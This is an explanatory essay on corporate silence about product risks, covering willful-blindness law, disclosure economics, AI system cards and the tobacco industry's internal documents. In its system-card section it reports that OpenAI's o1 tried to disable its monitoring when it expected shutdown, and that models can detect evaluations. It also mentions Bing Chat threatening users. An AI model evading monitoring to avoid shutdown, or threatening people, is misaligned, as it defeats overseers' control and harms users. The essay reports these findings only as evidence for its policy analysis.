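# Companies that researched inconvenient risks internally but downplayed them publicly

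## Three explanations for a company's silence about a risk

A company usually knows more about its product's dangers than outsiders do, because its engineers run the tests and its staff read the complaints. In many industries, its managers also decide how much of this information to publish. Some companies have used that position to mislead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes how cigarette makers and oil companies held research confirming a danger while they told the public that the science was uncertain. Downplaying means making public statements that present a risk as smaller or less certain than the company's own evidence shows.

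Many cases are harder to interpret because the company has said nothing about the risk. It may never have looked into it, or it may have found harm and kept quiet. These two failings look the same from outside, but a duty to test would address the first and a duty to disclose would address the second.

A company's silence about a risk has three main explanations. An *unstudied risk* is one the company had reason to suspect but never investigated. According to ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a law reporter's summary of a federal appeal, several makers of asbestos insulation neither tested their products for ill effects nor used research that had been public for over 30 years. A *suppressed finding* is a result the company obtained but that people who knew of it chose to withhold, alter or contradict in public, as the cigarette makers did with their own work on smoking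 and disease. *Organizational silence* occurs when a finding exists inside a company but does not reach those who could act on it or disclose it, without anyone deciding to hide it. For example, a test engineer's report of a fault might go to the wrong department, so that the executive who signs the public safety statement never learns of it.

Silence can also be innocent. A study may be too small or too noisy to support any conclusion, and publishing it could mislead people as badly as withholding it. A result may rest on private data, such as what users typed to a chatbot. Publication can also do damage, since a detailed account of a security flaw mainly helps attackers. Bommasani and colleagues count security and competition among the arguments against transparency, and they suggest that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. This gives outsiders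 a rough test of the security excuse, because a company with a real security reason can usually still say that a result exists and show it to someone who will keep it confidential.

Sometimes a company was silent because no one could yet have known about the risk. Asbestos manufacturers argued this before the Supreme Court of California in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), saying that even scientists at the forefront could not have known, when the products went on sale, that asbestos endangered users at the concentrations involved. *Borel* concerned the same material, so much depends on when a given product was sold and what had been published by then.

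Five questions help to tell these cases apart. The order matters, because an answer to one often decides whether the next is worth asking.

1. Did the company have reason to suspect the risk? Published research, a run of complaints or an odd test result would do. Without any of these its silence means little.
2. Did it investigate? If it had reason to and did not, the risk is unstudied.
3. What did it find? The answer may be harm, no harm, or nothing firm enough to report.
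4. Who knew? A result that never left the laboratory suggests organizational silence. One that reached the people who drafted the public statements suggests something worse.
5. What did the company then say? The fair comparison is with what it knew on the day it spoke, and later science does not count.

### What courts count as knowledge

Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a century because many laws punish only people who acted knowingly. *Actual knowledge* is what a plaintiff or prosecutor can show a company knew. *Constructive knowledge* is what the company should have known if it had taken reasonable care. *Willful blindness*, which falls between the two, means believing that a fact is highly probable and acting to avoid confirming it. US courts treat it as knowledge.

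The test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about deep fryers. SEB, a French appliance maker, held a US patent on a fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had agreed to supply fryers to SEB's American competitor Sunbeam. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, which had no US patent markings because it was made for a foreign market, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. SEB had no direct evidence to the contrary.

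The appeals court had found against Pentalpha for deliberately disregarding a known risk. Eight of the nine justices thought that standard too loose but upheld the result, and they set out two requirements:

- the defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists;
- the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha met both requirements when the evidence is read in SEB's favor. It had researched the market and thought the SEB fryer worth copying. Its chief executive, a named inventor on numerous US patents, knew that goods made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. The strongest evidence was that Pentalpha had not told its lawyer the fryer was a copy. The justices could imagine no motive for withholding this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

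Willful blindness counts as knowledge, while carelessness does not, for two reasons. The traditional reason is that people who arrange not to know a fact are as much to blame as people who know it. The Court added a more practical reason, that anyone who knows enough to avoid proof of a fact in effect already knows the fact. Neither reason applies to someone who was merely inattentive. Under the Court's definitions, a reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent one should have known of it but did not. Constructive knowledge belongs with negligence because it is a judgment about the care a company took and requires no proof of what anyone there believed.

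Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted the moral argument, asking whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He thought juries didn't need the doctrine because they could infer actual knowledge from the same evasive conduct. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) that the Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and that the ruling potentially extends beyond patent law to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

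The test is hard to meet against a company that never studied a risk. The Court faulted the lower court's standard partly because it required no active effort to avoid the truth. So a manufacturer that suspects a problem and does nothing is probably not willfully blind, though it may well be negligent. Deciding not to collect evidence because the result might be unwelcome comes closer to willful blindness, especially if somebody cancelled a planned study. Even then, a plaintiff would have to prove that the company thought the harm highly probable. The limits of the rule are somewhat unclear, because one of the lower-court decisions the Court cited treats ignorance as deliberate when a person had facts making crime particularly likely and intentionally failed to investigate.

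### Safety evaluations and system cards

In the AI industry, much of the evidence on whether a company investigated a risk comes from its safety evaluations. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its behavior line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it will do. Staff give the model a task or place it in a staged situation and record how often it does something dangerous. In red-teaming, a common form of this work, testers act as attackers. *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, a CBS News report from November 2025, described the team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests each new version of its model Claude, with particular attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most large AI companies had similar teams. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test, so the companies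 largely policed themselves.

A *system card*, also called a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The entries can be quite specific. Bommasani and colleagues cite the card for o1, in which OpenAI reported that the model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of tests where it had reason to believe that its operators were watching it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal.

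Cards also contain dated forecasts, which help anyone see what a company suspected and when. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, which it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. That May, it added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

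Still, the developer chooses what goes into the card. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a reassuring test result may understate what the model would do in ordinary use. A company can therefore investigate a risk in good faith and wrongly report no harm.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Researchers had compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry since at least 2020, mostly over the funding of academic research. Two 2025 publications extended the comparison to AI policy. The earlier, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), objects to the demand that regulators wait for strong evidence of harm. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries followed over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which they promoted biased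 science to cast doubt on the risk, then told the press that nobody knew enough to act. To illustrate, it prints three quotations that are hard to tell apart once their subjects are removed. They come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The similarity is good evidence of a shared rhetoric but rather poor evidence of shared bad faith, since a request for more evidence can be sincere, and is sometimes right.

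Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly when they ask where the evidence is supposed to come from. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant announced in February 2023 that occasionally became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues attribute this to public relations. They may be right, but the silence has more than one possible explanation. Microsoft may have traced the cause and kept the analysis to itself, or it may have fixed the symptoms without a full inquiry.

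Casper and colleagues also describe an incentive against writing things down. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, an engineer's email about a hazard can become the plaintiff's strongest evidence, so lawyers advise companies to limit what they put in writing. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to require documentation. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. They argue that limited evidence may justify delaying substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process rules, such as compulsory risk assessments and incident reports, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

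The California report followed in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Bommasani and colleagues take from tobacco the lesson that companies need to disclose their internal research, and from oil the lesson that independent experts need to check what companies claim, an approach they call "trust but verify". They do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies, or that AI will follow the same course, though people who repeat the comparison tend to leave out this caveat.

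These two groups settled on the same historical cases despite disagreeing about how much proof regulation needs. Bommasani was also the first author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticized for setting the evidentiary bar too high and for leaving out the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. The article later gained a note about several authors' unlisted affiliations.

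The main objection to the comparison is that harm from AI is far less settled than harm from smoking. When cigarette makers professed doubt, they were contradicting published results. Studies in the early 1950s had tied smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General formally drew the link in 1964. Many of the gravest AI risks are predictions, and experts disagree about how likely they are. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say there are no past data to calibrate an estimate of the risk from a future human-level AI. A developer that calls such a risk uncertain may be honestly describing its own evidence.

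This is a good reason not to treat the tobacco story as evidence that AI is dangerous. It is a weaker objection to using the comparison to judge whether a company downplayed a risk, because that depends on how its public statements compare with its own findings, however tentative. Oil is the closer parallel because Exxon's scientists had projections of future warming, and an outsider can compare a press statement with a projection just as well as with a measured death rate.

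Some commenters on a draft of the California report also objected that AI companies volunteer far more than tobacco or oil companies did, through system cards, published safety frameworks and invited red-teaming. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for more regulation of his own industry, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company has made openness about AI's dangers part of its philosophy. In *Smokescreen*, an essay that argues for the tobacco parallel, Hiscott (2025) concedes that this openness limits the parallel. She also offers a cynical reading, that executives stress the dangers so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. Amodei told CBS News that his concerns are genuine and that outsiders can already verify some of what the company says.

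His motives are difficult to judge from outside, and the comparison does not depend on them. The disclosures are real and count in a company's favor on the risks they cover, but they are weak evidence about other risks. A developer can publish pages of weapons tests and still say nothing about how months of conversation with its chatbot affect a lonely fifteen-year-old. All three explanations for that silence remain possible.

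## Why a company may prefer not to study a risk, and what its silence tells outsiders

A company that suspects a danger has to decide whether to pay for a study that might confirm it. If the study does confirm it, the company has to decide whether to tell anyone. Legal scholars and economists have worked out what a company that cares only about its costs would do in each case. Their answers help outsiders guess why a real company has said nothing.

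### The incentive to stay ignorant

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, law professor Wagner (1997) argued that US courts in effect penalize manufacturers for testing their products. Wagner focused on slow harms such as cancer, which may appear decades after exposure. To win a lawsuit, a victim needs scientific research showing that the product can cause an illness like hers. The manufacturer is best able to produce that research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody will, leaving the victim without a case. But if the manufacturer runs a study and finds harm, it gives her lawyer the missing evidence.

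Thorough testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some states excuse a company that did state-of-the-art research and still could not have known of the hazard, a defense that asbestos makers raised in *Anderson*. Other states reject this defense, and plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue. Even in a state that allows it, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short, and the company's own adverse results then count against it.

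When Wagner wrote, chemical regulation also discouraged companies from studying risks. Companies had to report adverse results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could then demand more tests or restrict sales. The agency was unlikely to act against a company with nothing to report. Government laboratories could not make up for the missing research. By 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances that federal agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years.

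A company's failure to investigate a risk is evidence against it only when the uncertainty was preventable, meaning that a reasonable investment in research would have resolved it. Wagner separates preventable uncertainty from "trans-scientific" questions, a term from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, which research cannot practically answer. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others.

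Preventable uncertainty seems to have been common. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Using a random sample, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) concluded that the simplest safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals. In a National Research Council comparison that Wagner also cited, 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which the law required companies to test, had enough data for at least a partial assessment of health hazards, compared with only about 10% of unregulated chemicals.

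This is good evidence that companies test when the law makes them, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits stops them from testing otherwise, since a company might skip tests just to save money. The figures also include only research that outsiders could find, so a study that a company kept private would have looked the same as no study.

A small example shows the incentive. Suppose a firm thinks its product is harmful with probability 0.2, and a study costing 1 would settle the question. If the product is harmful, the firm can remedy it for 40 or do nothing, in which case its customers lose 60. Without a study, they recover only 30 on average because many of them cannot prove what injured them. With a study, they could recover the full 60, so a firm that finds harm will pay for the remedy.

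- Not studying costs 0.2 × 30 = 6.
- Studying costs 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.

The firm chooses not to study the risk, and not mainly because of the study's price. Even a free study would leave it with an expected cost of 8, which is more than the cost of not studying. Stronger suspicion makes studying less attractive still. If the probability of harm rises to 0.9, not studying costs 27 and studying costs 37, widening the gap from 3 to 10. As long as liability for unstudied harm is lower than the cost of the remedy, a firm with more reason to suspect a danger has more to lose by studying it. Deciding not to study a risk for this reason is *deliberate avoidance*.

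Now suppose that courts charge the firm 60 whether or not it studied the risk. Not studying costs 12 on average and studying still costs 9, so the firm runs the study. It prefers to study whenever liability for unstudied harm exceeds 45, which is the 40 for the remedy plus 5, the cost of a study divided by its one-in-five chance of finding anything.

The second rule resembles strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability leads firms to acquire the right amount of information. In the example, a firm that must pay the full 60 faces the same losses as society, so it studies the product whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost of the study.

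Wagner objects that this result assumes plaintiffs have another source of information. A court can order the firm to pay 60 for an unstudied product only if the victims can prove their case without the study. Her objection seems right for slow diseases with many possible causes. It is much weaker when the injury follows quickly, or when the disease is so rare that it points to a single product, and she accepts that her argument may not hold in those cases. A teenager's depression after months of talking to a chatbot is closer to the slow diseases, because it also has many possible causes.

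Ignorance of a risk protects a company only until someone else discovers the risk. Wagner (2004) therefore argues that companies with a lot at stake will also pay to discredit public research suggesting that their activities are harmful. Outsiders can observe such attacks more easily than a decision not to run a study. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she proposes changing the liability rules so that corporations must investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know.

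### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring companies to publish their results to prevent them from suppressing findings can leave more risks unstudied. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled firms that each sell a different product. No firm knows at first how harmful its product is, but each can pay to find out. Buyers know the range of possible harms but not whether a given firm has done a study.

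When disclosure is voluntary and firms are not liable for harm, they publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones, which makes studying a risk attractive. A duty to disclose makes a study less valuable because the firm can no longer hide a bad result. A firm that does no study also arouses less suspicion under such a duty. Buyers who know that firms must publish take silence to mean that the firm has no information, so they assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, they would suspect something worse.

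Fewer firms study their products when disclosure is mandatory, but buyers learn everything the remaining firms find. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

The problem would disappear if the government could also decide exactly which tests firms must run, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They point out that US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier, and mattress makers to test resistance to an open flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke was toxic. Even so, Polinsky and Shavell's model supports pairing a duty to publish with compulsory risk assessments like those Casper and colleagues want for AI.

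Strict liability would also remove the conflict. Buyers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk, so in the model mandatory disclosure makes no difference. This again depends on victims being able to prove their case.

Other models lead to different conclusions. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Some of that information is mere foreknowledge, which does not make the thing for sale more valuable, so paying to acquire it can be wasteful. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* considers owners who know more than buyers even before they investigate, as a company with a worrying run of complaints would. In that case, a duty to disclose no longer produces the ideal outcome, and a voluntary rule works better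 under certain conditions. The theory does not show how large the effect is in practice, a question that came up again over Meta's research on young users.

### When silence is bad news

Buyers can sometimes infer what a company is hiding from its silence. The economist Sanford Grossman explained why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may state it or stay vague, but cannot lie. If he says a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

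Suppose every firm has studied its product and harm is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers at first assume that a silent firm's product has average harm, 0.5, so every firm below 0.5 gains by publishing its result. Once those firms have published, the average among the silent ones is 0.75, so firms below 0.75 publish too. The average rises to 0.875, and the process continues until only the worst firm has no reason to publish. Economists call this *unraveling*. Milgrom (1979) similarly concluded that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavorable. He later published this working paper as *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

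In practice, many companies stay silent without buyers assuming the worst. If unraveling always worked, buyers would infer the bad finding from the silence, and no company could suppress one for long. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a version of this puzzle in financial markets, where managers often withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price. He argued that investors do not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

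### How many silent companies are hiding something

In a numerical version of Dye's idea, harm is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each firm has studied its product only with probability q. When a firm says nothing, buyers assume its product's harm is t. A firm that knows the harm is below t will publish, because buyers will then think better of its product, while a firm that finds harm above t will keep quiet.

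The silent group has two parts. Firms that never studied make up a share 1 − q of all firms, and their average harm is 1/2. Firms that studied and found harm above t make up a share q(1 − t), and their average harm is (1 + t)/2. Buyers' assumption is correct only if t equals the average for the whole silent group:

t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + q(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

This simplifies to qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

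t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

Polinsky and Shavell use the same condition in a more general form. The share of silent firms that studied their products is 1 − √(1 − q). The table gives the results for 100 firms, rounded to whole numbers.

| Probability of having studied (q) | Harm assumed from silence (t) | Firms that publish | Silent, never studied | Silent, hiding a bad result | Share of silent firms that studied |
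|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 29 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 68 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The number of firms hiding a bad result hardly changes between the first two rows, but silence becomes much more suspicious because far fewer firms have an innocent reason for it. A silent firm is probably not hiding a bad result when half of the firms have done a study, but it probably is when nine in ten have.

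At q = 0.5, buyers assume a harm of 0.59 for every silent firm. This hurts firms that never studied the risk, whose true average is 0.5, and helps firms hiding results, whose true average is about 0.79.

An outsider rarely knows q, but can often count how many firms have published. In this example, the share of firms that publish equals the share of silent firms that are hiding something, as the table shows. The two shares match because the example spreads harm evenly, so the publication rate is a rough guide at best. For Wagner's chemicals, it would mean that fewer than 20% of the silent manufacturers had a bad result, which fits her view that most of them had never looked. Some of the published research came from government laboratories, though, so the true share could be even lower.

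The same figures show why a duty to disclose can stop firms from testing. Suppose a product's price falls one for one with the harm buyers expect. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that studies its product gains t − h if it finds harm h below t, and loses nothing if it finds more. The average gain is t²/2, or about 0.17 when q is 0.5. Under mandatory disclosure, good and bad results cancel out, so the average gain is zero and no firm would pay for a study. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model still gain a little, because they can adjust their prices and sales to what they learn.

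### Where the assumptions fail

These models assume that companies may stay silent but never lie. Grossman justified this by considering only statements that anyone can check for free after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. But a claim that a product does not cause cancer may take decades to check, and the cigarette makers publicly downplayed the risks as well as keeping quiet about their research. When companies can mislead at little risk to themselves, outsiders may learn no more from a reassuring statement than from silence.

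Each firm in the example also has only one result to publish or hide, whereas real companies run many tests over several years. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) criticize the earlier theory for this, because a manager deciding whether to disclose one piece of news must also consider what else the company may soon learn. A company with several results can publish the best one and appear open.

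Another assumption, that firms which never studied their products are no more dangerous than average, is doubtful. In the first example, a firm with stronger suspicions had more reason not to check, so the unstudied products may include some of the worst. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that if firms start with different beliefs about their products, buyers should expect above-average harm from a firm that chose not to investigate. Proof that a company never ran a study would clear it of suppressing a finding, but would be little evidence that the product is safe.

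The calculation also assumes that q is common knowledge. An outsider can estimate q where testing is compulsory or routine. By late 2025, most large AI companies had teams that tested whether their models would help with weapons, so a system card that omitted the subject would have been suspicious. Silence is much harder to interpret when few companies are known to study the risk. Buyers must also notice the omission, and many people never read a safety document closely enough to do so.

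Companies may also withhold results for innocent reasons, such as privacy or security concerns, which would make the figures in the table's last column too high. Fear of lawsuits would make them too low, because a firm that might otherwise publish a mildly bad result to reassure buyers might keep it secret if a plaintiff could use it in court.

Penalties for silence do not reliably increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, makes the seller disclose less often. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. This result may not apply to products that injure people, because money compensates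 poorly for lost health.

A company that never studied a risk would like to prove it, because buyers would then stop suspecting it of hiding a study. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the company cannot prove this, since a private auditor has no way to confirm that its files contain no study. The state can investigate further because it can issue subpoenas and compel sworn testimony.

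## Proving what a company knew: the tobacco documents

US courts have used those powers more thoroughly on cigarette makers than on almost any other industry. Lawsuits and settlements have put roughly 70 million pages of the companies' internal papers into public archives, so anyone can compare what staff wrote privately with what the companies told smokers. The papers show that companies hid results or avoided research in the first place, and that Philip Morris did both.

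### Smoking and cancer, 1953 to 1962

On February 2, 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, completed an internal survey of the published research on tobacco and cancer. He concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Teague ran no experiments of his own, so his survey shows only that a competent employee had read the literature and found it persuasive.

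The public evidence grew stronger that year. Time's article *Beyond Any Doubt* reported a study by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham. The surgeon Alton Ochsner said the study proved that tobacco tar contains something that causes cancer.

The companies responded jointly on January 4, 1954, with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers." The signers, who included the presidents of Reynolds, Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson, said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They also promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill had convinced the companies' chief executives that funding science and amplifying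 the skeptics would serve them better than shunning science.

Edward Darr, the president of Reynolds, signed the Frank Statement eleven months after Teague finished his survey. The timing suggests that Darr had read the survey but does not prove it. Some of the statement's wording was also defensible in 1954. Gladys Kessler (2006), the federal judge who ruled against the industry in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, accepted this, writing in one heading that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 although scientists had not yet reached a consensus. She still found fraud because, according to her next headings, the companies recognized the growing evidence internally but publicly denied a link that their own documents acknowledged.

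By 1962 some of that evidence came from research the industry had paid for. SourceWatch's wiki article *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* summarizes an internal appraisal by Alan Rodgman, a senior Reynolds chemist. Studies by the industry's research committee had isolated carcinogens in cigarette smoke and produced tumors with it. Rodgman seems to have argued that the companies should learn more about their products in case the government tried to regulate them.

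### Nicotine, 1963 to 1994

On July 17, 1963, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". The memo was about nicotine research that the company's British parent had commissioned from the Battelle institute in Geneva. Earlier that month, while the US Surgeon General's advisory committee was preparing its 1964 report on smoking, Yeaman had cabled the parent company that Brown & Williamson's president agreed it would be undesirable to give the committee the Battelle work. The cable is better evidence that the company suppressed a finding than the famous memo is, because it was sent to someone and records a decision to withhold the research.

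On April 14, 1994, the chief executives of the seven largest American tobacco companies each testified to a House subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive. *The whole truth and nothing but the truth* (Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, 2005) compares this testimony with Yeaman's memo and concludes that internal documents showed the executives knew nicotine was addictive.

That conclusion is fair for the industry but harder to prove for each witness. The memo was written 31 years before the hearing, and only one of the seven executives ran Brown & Williamson. The executives had also testified about what they believed. Federal prosecutors investigated possible perjury and brought no charges.

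SourceWatch reproduces Kessler's finding that Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote a memo to the group's president, Horace Kornegay, on May 1, 1972. Panzer told him that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The memo is strong evidence of the purpose of the companies' public statements, and it is hard to reconcile with the Frank Statement's promise of disinterested research. It cannot show what the companies knew about disease, because it contains no scientific result.

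### The research companies avoided

The companies reportedly agreed not to do certain biological research on smoking in their own laboratories, an understanding later known as the "gentleman's agreement". One firm's bad results could have hurt them all in court. The evidence for the agreement comes largely from later memos and testimony, and some firms evidently broke it. Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president of Philip Morris, wrote in November 1968 that he had reason to think other companies were doing such work. He believed one had moved its biomedical research to new facilities in extreme secrecy.

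Reynolds had a laboratory in Winston-Salem where staff exposed animals to smoke. In 1970 it abruptly closed the laboratory and dismissed the researchers, and former employees later described handing over their notebooks to the company's lawyers. The closing alone is weak evidence of deliberate avoidance, because a company may close a laboratory to save money. Saving money is a weaker explanation for handing over the notebooks, which held work Reynolds had already paid for. Closing the laboratory prevented new results, and sending the notebooks to the legal department also put existing ones out of reach.

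A March 1980 memo by William Dunn, a senior scientist at Philip Morris, gives a motive for avoiding research. Dunn wrote that when the families of dead smokers sued, companies maintained that the industry was "ignorant of any relationship between smoking and disease" and that its laboratories did no work on biological systems. By Dunn's account, the industry was using ignorance as a defense, which fits Wagner's view that the law rewarded it. The defense was untrue of Philip Morris, which had owned a biological research laboratory for almost ten years.

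### Philip Morris's laboratory in Germany

Diethelm and colleagues traced the history of that laboratory through the company's files. Wakeham wanted Philip Morris to do its own biological research so that outside findings would no longer surprise it. In 1969 he proposed an in-house facility to expose animals to smoke and test for cancer. Joseph Cullman, the chairman and chief executive, had serious reservations. In February 1970 he agreed instead to have research done under contract in Europe, which he thought carried relatively little risk of repercussions in the US.

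That April, Wakeham recommended buying INBIFO, a research institute in Cologne, as a place to do things the company was "reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary.

The way Philip Morris communicated with INBIFO, its laboratory in Cologne, points to concealment, even though many companies own foreign laboratories for ordinary reasons. Philip Morris appointed Ragnar Rylander, a professor in Sweden, as an intermediary. Officially a consultant to the company's Swiss subsidiary, he summarized INBIFO's reports for Thomas Osdene, a scientist at Philip Morris in the US. In 1977 an executive reprimanded a researcher who had suggested posting samples straight to Cologne. The executive explained that the company had gone to great pains to eliminate written contact with INBIFO, offered a dummy mailing address instead, and asked for every copy of the researcher's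 letter. In an undated handwritten note, Osdene asked colleagues to send important documents to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

INBIFO tested sidestream smoke, which rises from the burning tip of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke a nonsmoker breathes. In a 21-day experiment reported in July 1982, rats breathed either sidestream smoke or the mainstream smoke that a smoker inhales. The mainstream group recovered from each day's exposure by the next morning, while the sidestream group still had shaggy fur and wheezed. The researchers estimated that they would have needed two to four times the dose to get the same effects from mainstream smoke. Rylander had written to Osdene in January 1982 about damage to the rats' nasal tissue, some of it more extensive than anyone had seen before.

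Diethelm and colleagues found more than 800 INBIFO reports on sidestream smoke from 1981 to 1989. The laboratory does not appear to have published a paper on the subject until 1994, and the researchers found no sign that it ever published the rat results. In court in 2002, Philip Morris still rejected the statement that other people's smoke causes disease. Three weeks of heavy exposure in rats could not have proved that it does, but the company withheld evidence that bore directly on the question while it financed studies that cast doubt on the danger.

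The laboratory became more open about its tobacco research after 1990. Of the 53 papers INBIFO listed for 1972 to 1989, only eight mentioned tobacco, cigarettes, lung cancer or nicotine in their titles, although about 80% of its work was for Philip Morris. From 1990 to 1998, 48 of 76 did. In 1990 Philip Morris's outside lawyers had advised the company that American plaintiffs could obtain INBIFO's documents through discovery, and Diethelm and colleagues suspect that this advice explains the change. But some people inside the company favored publication, and in 1997 a senior executive pressed two colleagues to submit particular INBIFO studies to scientific journals.

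Diethelm, Rielle and McKee, who wrote the article, had a stake in the story. Rylander had sued Diethelm and Rielle for libel over a press statement about his conduct and his ties to the industry, and McKee appeared as a witness. In December 2003, a Geneva court found that the statement was true. The article also agrees with a 1996 sworn declaration by Ian Uydess, a former Philip Morris scientist. He said that hardly anyone there knew about INBIFO and described an "inner company" working on a need-to-know basis. Most employees were silent about the sidestream results because they had never heard of them. This resembles organizational silence, except that a few executives had arranged it.

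### Research under lawyers' control

Other research stayed in the US, where lawyers supervised it. Attorney-client privilege keeps what clients and lawyers tell each other for legal advice confidential, and a related rule protects papers written to prepare for a lawsuit. Neither rule covers ordinary laboratory results, but a company can claim that one does and force its opponents to contest every file. People suing AI companies may face the same problem.

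The industry's research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, normally awarded grants on the advice of a board of scientists, but lawyers had a large part in choosing its "special projects". Kessler discussed these projects in a part of her ruling on research directed by executives and lawyers, which also covered the recruitment of expert witnesses and three special accounts that lawyers ran. The projects could produce testimony that helped the companies, and the lawyers' involvement gave the companies a reason to call the paperwork privileged.

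Kessler rejected many of the privilege claims. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprints a passage in which she accused the lawyers of sheltering behind baseless claims of privilege and of carrying out policies to destroy documents.

A damaging memo may describe something the company never did. Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted* described a memo by Murray Senkus, a research manager at Reynolds, on how to invalidate internal research reports. Senkus wrote that the company could cite misinterpreted data as a reason, or have the authors rewrite sections that seemed objectionable. He noted that Reynolds already invalidated about 15 reports a year for faults such as inaccuracy. The memo looks bad because lawyers had been advising on the subject, but nothing presented in court that day suggested that Reynolds had removed reports from its files.

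### How the papers came out

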